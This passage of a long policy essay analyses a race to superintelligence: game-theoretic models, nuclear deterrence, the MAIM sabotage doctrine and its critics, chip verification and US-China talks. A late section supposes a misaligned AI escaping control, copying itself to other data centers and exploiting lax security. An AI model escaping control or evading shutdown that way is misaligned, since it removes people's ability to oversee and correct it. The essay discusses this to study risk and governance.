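- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if the other does and races if the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A large lead makes a fourth result possible, called Subversion, in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because that is its best chance of overtaking. A leader's restraint can therefore encourage its rival to race. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and above that range both states pause.

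Unilateral pauses seem to contradict Tan, since in his model a country that is sure its rival will deploy ignores the disaster. The difference is that a pausing state can still win here. Even against a racing rival of equal ability, it has about an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, the world gets a safe system instead of a risky one, so pausing makes a catastrophe less likely. If that chance were zero, *C* would cancel and racing would always be better. Pausing here is closer to developing superintelligence very carefully than to the complete halt that a moratorium suggests.

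In these models, the risk of a shared disaster deters a state only if the state can make the disaster less likely by holding back. A Cold War superpower clearly made nuclear war less likely by not launching its missiles. But a state that stops its AI project reduces the danger only if its rivals also stop, slow down, or take more care because they are under less pressure.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the consequences of losing control more seriously, citing growing public concern, new safety institutes and international declarations. They admit that the conditions for a moratorium still look limited. Governments may also found safety institutes to manage smaller dangers, so these steps do not show that leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a catastrophe.

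### Whether the winner would take everything

The case for racing depends heavily on how much the winner stands to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes President Trump expressing a similar view: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

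In Tan's example, the preemption threshold rises from 20 to 40 if the loser keeps a quarter of the prize, and to 100 if it keeps 40%. If a disaster would cause a loss of 100, the suicide region disappears when the loser keeps about 45%. Roussel and colleagues find the same tendency. When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the loss at which equally capable states pause whatever their rivals do falls from 8.9 to about 5.9.

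Tan proposes a treaty with a windfall clause, which would guarantee the loser of the race a share of the gains. But if superintelligence gave the winner complete dominance, nobody could force the winner to share them. Fearon described the same commitment problem in ordinary wars. The promise would be believable only if the loser kept some bargaining power, and then the winner's dominance would not be complete.

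His other proposal is a large deposit, which a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. Unlike *D*, this loss would fall only on the leader, so it would not cancel. In his example, a disaster would make each country lose 100, and a deposit of 50 would raise the preemption threshold from 20 to 70. To make the leader account for both countries' losses, the deposit would have to be 200, and Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe. A government could demand a smaller deposit from companies under its control, but no higher authority exists to collect one from a government.

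Some critics doubt that the winner would gain so much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people who favor racing overestimate its private benefits and underestimate its risks. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They point out that this would also make the race more dangerous, because a larger advantage would give a rival a stronger reason to start a war before it lost the race.

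The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries have gained more from spreading major technologies through the whole economy than from inventing them first. Spreading them takes skills, institutions and decades. On this view, a country could lose the race to build the best model and still do better if its factories, hospitals and armed forces adopted AI sooner. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models while China puts more effort into adoption. They also accept that a second mover might gain by learning from the first, which would change their results.

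Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, sees similar delays in the military. An AI might design an excellent swarm of drones, but a country would still have to build factories, make the drones and train its forces to use them. Each step requires thousands of decisions by people with different interests and information. Organizing this work well could therefore matter more than having a better design.

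AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a nuclear bomb transforms a country's position as soon as it has one, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. If that is right, a country six months behind in AI has a slightly worse tool and can keep improving it. The commentary concedes that superintelligence might instead give its creator a lasting lead.

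That concession matters because the race is for superintelligence. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them, but an advanced AI might do much of the planning, programming and research itself. Because laboratories can use new models in their own research immediately, slow diffusion is a stronger objection to claims of immediate economic dominance than to the fear that one laboratory's lead could grow quickly. The leading laboratory's government would still have to deal with another great power's weapons before it could use that lead to control that power.

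### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon doubts that superintelligence would let a country conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even enormous economic growth from AI would not change that. He compares war before the bomb to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore win even if it is weaker.

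To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The attacker could not rehearse the operation against the real enemy, and Fearon doubts that even an excellent AI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

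The defender could also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, choosing its moves by coin toss so that no AI could predict them, or moving submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal. Bombs can also arrive by routes that missile defenses don't cover. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of its concerns about American missile defense.

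Fearon intends his argument to cover superintelligence too, but he objects to debates in which one side can always invent another power for it. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders. His approach is useful because he examines what an attacker would have to do. It is less reassuring about methods nobody has thought of yet, and people who fear superintelligence expect a superintelligent AI to find such methods.

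The more practical difficulty is that an enemy might find a weakness in US nuclear forces long before the United States could repair it. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that AI-driven breakthroughs might prevent the United States from responding to an attack. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. AI could move much faster. If predictions of protein structures had kept improving at their 1994 to 2016 rate, they would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s.

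The attacker would also need time to build the sensors, missiles or other equipment its discovery required, so a breakthrough on a computer would not bring instant victory. A cyberattack on command systems would need much less equipment and is the more urgent worry. Generous and colleagues think the United States could probably always keep some means of devastating retaliation if it prepared a wide variety of weapons, though they warn that this could start a destabilizing arms race. They agree with Fearon more than their warning suggests. The nuclear balance would probably survive as long as governments kept changing their forces, but it could become less secure in the meantime.

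Nuclear forces that survived would weaken one reason to race, because losing the race would no longer mean conquest. In Tan's terms, the loser would keep a share of the prize. But these forces would not affect *D*, since a misaligned AI might not care about the cities that retaliation would destroy. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own.

They would also calm the race only if leaders trusted them. In his chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. During the Cold War, American leaders feared a missile gap that did not exist. A government that thinks second place means subjugation will race just as hard if it is wrong, and if it believes its rival is about to win, it may attack while it still can.

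## Could threats of sabotage create a balance between AI powers?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to supply the deterrent that a race to superintelligence lacks. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed it in March 2025. They expect a state to disable any rival project that seems close to superintelligence. If every state expects this, they argue, none will try to build it.

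### Why a state might sabotage its rival

A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone could respond to them, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare its advantage to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. A rival could not rely on the state's promise never to use this advantage. The rival would also be in danger if the state lost control of its system, so the rival has a reason to intervene in either case.

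It may also have the means. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to hide or put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt.

The original paper arranges the attacks as an escalation ladder. A state would start with spying and covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and, at the top, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

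Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will behave like this whether or not anyone recommends it. To make the result less dangerous, they want governments to do several things in advance:

- Tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how the response would escalate.
- Prepare ways of sabotaging AI projects, so that the threat is believable.
- Build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
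- Avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.
- Allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from a data center running an ordinary chatbot.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months. But the first two claims already include that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The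 25% is better understood as the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States backs down. Neither figure covers the outcome MAIM's inventors want most, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and no attack is necessary.

### Preventing instead of punishing

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and the retaliation still punishes the attacker if it comes late. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival achieves superintelligence, because afterwards the rival may be able to block any response.

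Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made MAD effective, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and a retaliatory force very likely to survive an attack and reach its targets. They find that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur. They also note that MAD worked even though its assumptions never fully held.

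That answers the objections about retaliation, but it also costs MAIM much of the resemblance to the Cold War that its name implies. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues that the nuclear balance rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes a permanent policy. Schelling wanted each superpower's missiles to be safe from the other, but MAIM requires each side's most valuable projects to stay exposed to attack.

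Attacks on nuclear weapons programs are a closer precedent for MAIM than MAD is, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing a bomb. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The United States also considered attacking the program of a stronger country, China. Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, but in September 1964 Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, even though satellite photographs showed a test site nearing completion. China tested its first bomb a month later.

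China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, though it could now. But a rival's superintelligence might end American power, which a few Chinese bombs did not threaten to do. The precedent therefore does not refute MAIM, but it counts against the assumption that a great power will attack whenever it sees a dangerous technology coming.

### Whether a rival would see the threshold coming

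On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its air filters. Five days earlier the Soviet Union had secretly tested its first atomic bomb. Scientists estimated the date of the test from how far the radioactive material had decayed, and President Truman announced the explosion on September 23.

The filters gave the United States excellent evidence that the Soviet Union had built a bomb, but no warning beforehand. The CIA had thought the first Soviet bomb was most likely to come in mid-1953, so a government planning to sabotage the project at the last moment would have believed it had almost four years left.

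AI may surprise governments in the same way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than leading American ones and needed much less infrastructure. President Trump called it a "wake-up call", according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not anticipated it. They learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it. A secret model would leave no radioactive dust, and a satellite photograph of a data center can show its size and heat but not the capabilities of the models trained there.

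Arnold thinks governments will rely too much on counting chips, data centers and computing power. R1's developers gave part of the credit to better algorithms, which are much harder to see. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread over many laboratories. Spying on them creates another problem, because an agent who can watch a rival's project can often copy it too.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose also that spies notice this 90% of the time, but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival is not close. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%. About two-thirds of alarms would be false, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed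 no immediate threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they answer that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. The escalation ladder also helps, because a state can respond to a doubtful alarm with a warning instead of a missile.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that the reasoning is circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need the inspections to know when sabotage is justified. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he describes as unprecedented and close to blackmail. Existing spying may be enough to start with, particularly against American laboratories with weak security, but it is less likely to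 reveal a project whose owners have decided to hide it.

### Where the line would be

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but superintelligence might emerge through hundreds of small improvements. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because if the United States advances in small steps, no single step gives China an obvious reason to risk war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. This is a sensible choice, since a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. But companies already use their models to help develop new ones, and the human share of the work could shrink for years without reaching zero on a particular day.

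Abecassis adds that a model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended. The model may also improve after training, when developers give it new tools. A line that reliably prevented recursion would therefore have to restrict much of AI companies' ordinary work.

He also worries that recursion comes too late, leaving a rival only days or weeks to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If recursion proved too fast, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. If warnings fail, the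 first minor acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

Vague threats can work, but the last suggestion conflicts with the claim that MAIM does not need anyone to identify the saboteur. A training run that fails mysteriously may look like an engineering fault. Even if the developers suspect sabotage, they cannot tell whose line they have crossed unless somebody takes responsibility. Anonymous attacks might slow a project, but an attack is a warning only if the victim can interpret it, and then the victim also knows whom to punish.

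### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

Developers save copies of a model throughout training and watch its performance closely. If someone corrupts a run, Abecassis notes, the developers can go back to an earlier copy and lose only the work done since. Destroying hardware is also difficult. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and has many owners, who could switch off their machines as soon as they noticed an attack.

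In exercises Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. If each side delays the other by six months, the leader is still ahead. The players could not know how well real attacks would work, but the exercises show that mutual sabotage need not lead to mutual restraint.

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a related objection in an earlier critique, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try.

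The answer depends on how reliable the sabotage is, and it has to be more reliable when success is worth more. Suppose an attempt at AI dominance requires resources worth 10, success is worth 100, and giving up is worth zero. If sabotage stopped 80% of attempts, trying would still be worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average. Sabotage would have to stop more than 90% of attempts to make trying worse than giving up, or more than 99% if success were worth 1,000.

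A state could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening an additional punishment. In the example with a prize of 100, if sabotage worked only half the time, a further loss of more than 80 whenever it worked would deter. Abecassis expects MAIM to need such punishments, which would mean attacking targets other than AI projects and taking a much greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go on. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push the rival toward safer ones, and protecting its project would take money away from research. If it refused to negotiate and fortified the project, other states would learn how far it was prepared to go. These are real advantages, especially if safety researchers can use the extra time. But if the rival keeps going under attack, the states are still racing, though more slowly and violently,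 and have not reached an equilibrium.

Dispersal makes the problem worse. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state could train models across many sites or build hardened data centers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja say this would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind its competitors. Their argument is convincing for the next few years, while a leading project still needs an enormous number of chips in a few places, but it may not hold after that. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, as it did in the years up to 2024, a project that fills eight large data centers today would need only one in two years.

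A commenter who defended the original paper on Wildeford and Delaney's site suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power centralized because they preferred to remain vulnerable together. They might, as the superpowers did when they agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses, but by then both superpowers had forces that could survive an attack. AI powers would lack that reassurance, and the agreement would also leave their projects within reach of criminals and terrorists. The same commenter proposed treating theft of a model as sabotage, since it narrows the leader's advantage, but theft would also put a dangerous system in more hands.

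### Attacks on a country that has nuclear weapons

In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might be afraid to sabotage an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that a vague warning can deter. But the threat deters damaging cyberattacks on the United States, and carrying out such attacks is one of the main things MAIM would require of China.

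A missile strike would be riskier still. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also repeats a warning from his earlier critique with Rehman and Mueller that the result might be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides watching for a moment that nobody can identify.

The United States might also refuse to accept MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the country promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centers and makes its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good communication. If both countries made such threats, each would be trying to convince the other that it cared more about AI than about avoiding a nuclear war.

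Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that sabotage is self-defense if a rival is trying to gain complete power over other states, and that international norms will come to accept it. They think the real choice is between attacks with agreed limits and attacks without any. Norms may be changing. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though during a war and not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

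Their reply works if states would attack anyway, but if they would not, a doctrine of preparing for attack adds a danger. Mazarr believes neither government currently expects a sudden, decisive shift in power. American officials assume the United States will stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

Whether there is a war may therefore depend on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the variables that make a preventive war more or less likely and apply them to a race for AGI. The newsletter Import AI's answer to whether the race makes war more likely was "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It described a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since keeping leaders ignorant of what AI may do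 sounds irresponsible, while informing them might tempt them to attack. MAIM falls on the side of informing them, because it needs leaders who believe that superintelligence could destroy their country's power and who are calm enough to begin with a warning.

Some planning has begun. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Washington research institute CNAS, advised the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommended diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or copy the technology if China got it first.

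### A misaligned AI that already exists

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters governments by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Sabotaging a misaligned AI would be what Schelling called brute force, which means overpowering an opponent rather than influencing its choices through threats. It would work only while people were stronger than the AI.

Sabotage might still help in an emergency. If an AI system escaped control in one country, another country could perhaps use cyber weapons to shut down the data centers the system was using. But the attackers would have to know about the escape, act before the system copied itself elsewhere, and convince the host government that they were not starting a war. A capable system might also exploit the same weak security that states would have to tolerate under MAIM. Mazarr expects many of the coming dangers to be separate incidents of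 misuse or lost control, which strikes on another country's AI industry would not fix.

MAIM could do more good earlier, by discouraging the unsupervised research most likely to produce a misaligned superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have reason to fear such a project. But the commenter who defended the original paper wrote that states have less incentive to sabotage each other if the gap between them is sure to stay small. Two rivals could then advance side by side, with the balance of power intact, until they built systems that neither could control, which is the outcome AI-risk thinkers most fear.

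The value of any delay also depends on how people use it. Delaney reasons that a successful MAIM regime is worth the chance of solving alignment in the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future shared by the United States and China. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy should not.

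### Agreements and ways of checking them

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are easier to see than an algorithm, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from superintelligence. However, the world would lose or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. States might still use threats to enforce the line. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data center that broke it. Unlike under MAIM, everyone would know the rule in advance, and breaking it would require something large and visible.

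One proposal for checking is location verification, in which a chip answers coded messages from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. This would show whether an exported chip was still in the country it was sold to, though not what it was computing.

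In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally record the parameters of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare records from a random sample of chips with the training their owner had declared. If 1% of a country's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, examining 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The method depends on inspectors knowing about every chip. They would miss chips that were smuggled or stockpiled before the agreement, and better algorithms would let a cheat do more with those chips each year.

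Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments will accept such measures without a strong reason, and think the fear of sabotage could provide one. They see MAIM as a way to reach an agreement, not a substitute for one. Delaney agrees that a MAIM regime could not last without verification, since each side would be tempted to break out first. He recommends research on verification regardless of one's view of MAIM, because any pause would require it. A crude threat might push states into talks, but it could also lead them to hide the projects that inspectors would need to see.

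Mazarr prefers reassurance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and protect its data centers and the rest of society against attack. In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

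These plans are closer than MAIM to the logic of protected missiles, because they reduce what an attacker could gain by striking first. They fit a world in which AI advances gradually and no lead is decisive. But in the world Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, these plans would also protect a project that was about to overpower everyone else.

The two governments have so far agreed to less than any of these plans propose. In September 2026 they announced regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' descriptions. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and China called them an AI dialogue. Their purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither description mentions inspections, sabotage or limits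 on training. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement concerns the use of AI in war and does not restrict what anyone may build. The leaders were further apart on broader AI policy, with Trump rejecting global regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation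 as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The incident channel could still be useful if either country turns to sabotage. A government whose data center failed could ask the other whether it was responsible before retaliating, though it would have to decide whether to believe the answer. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and took nine more years to agree on their first limits on strategic weapons.
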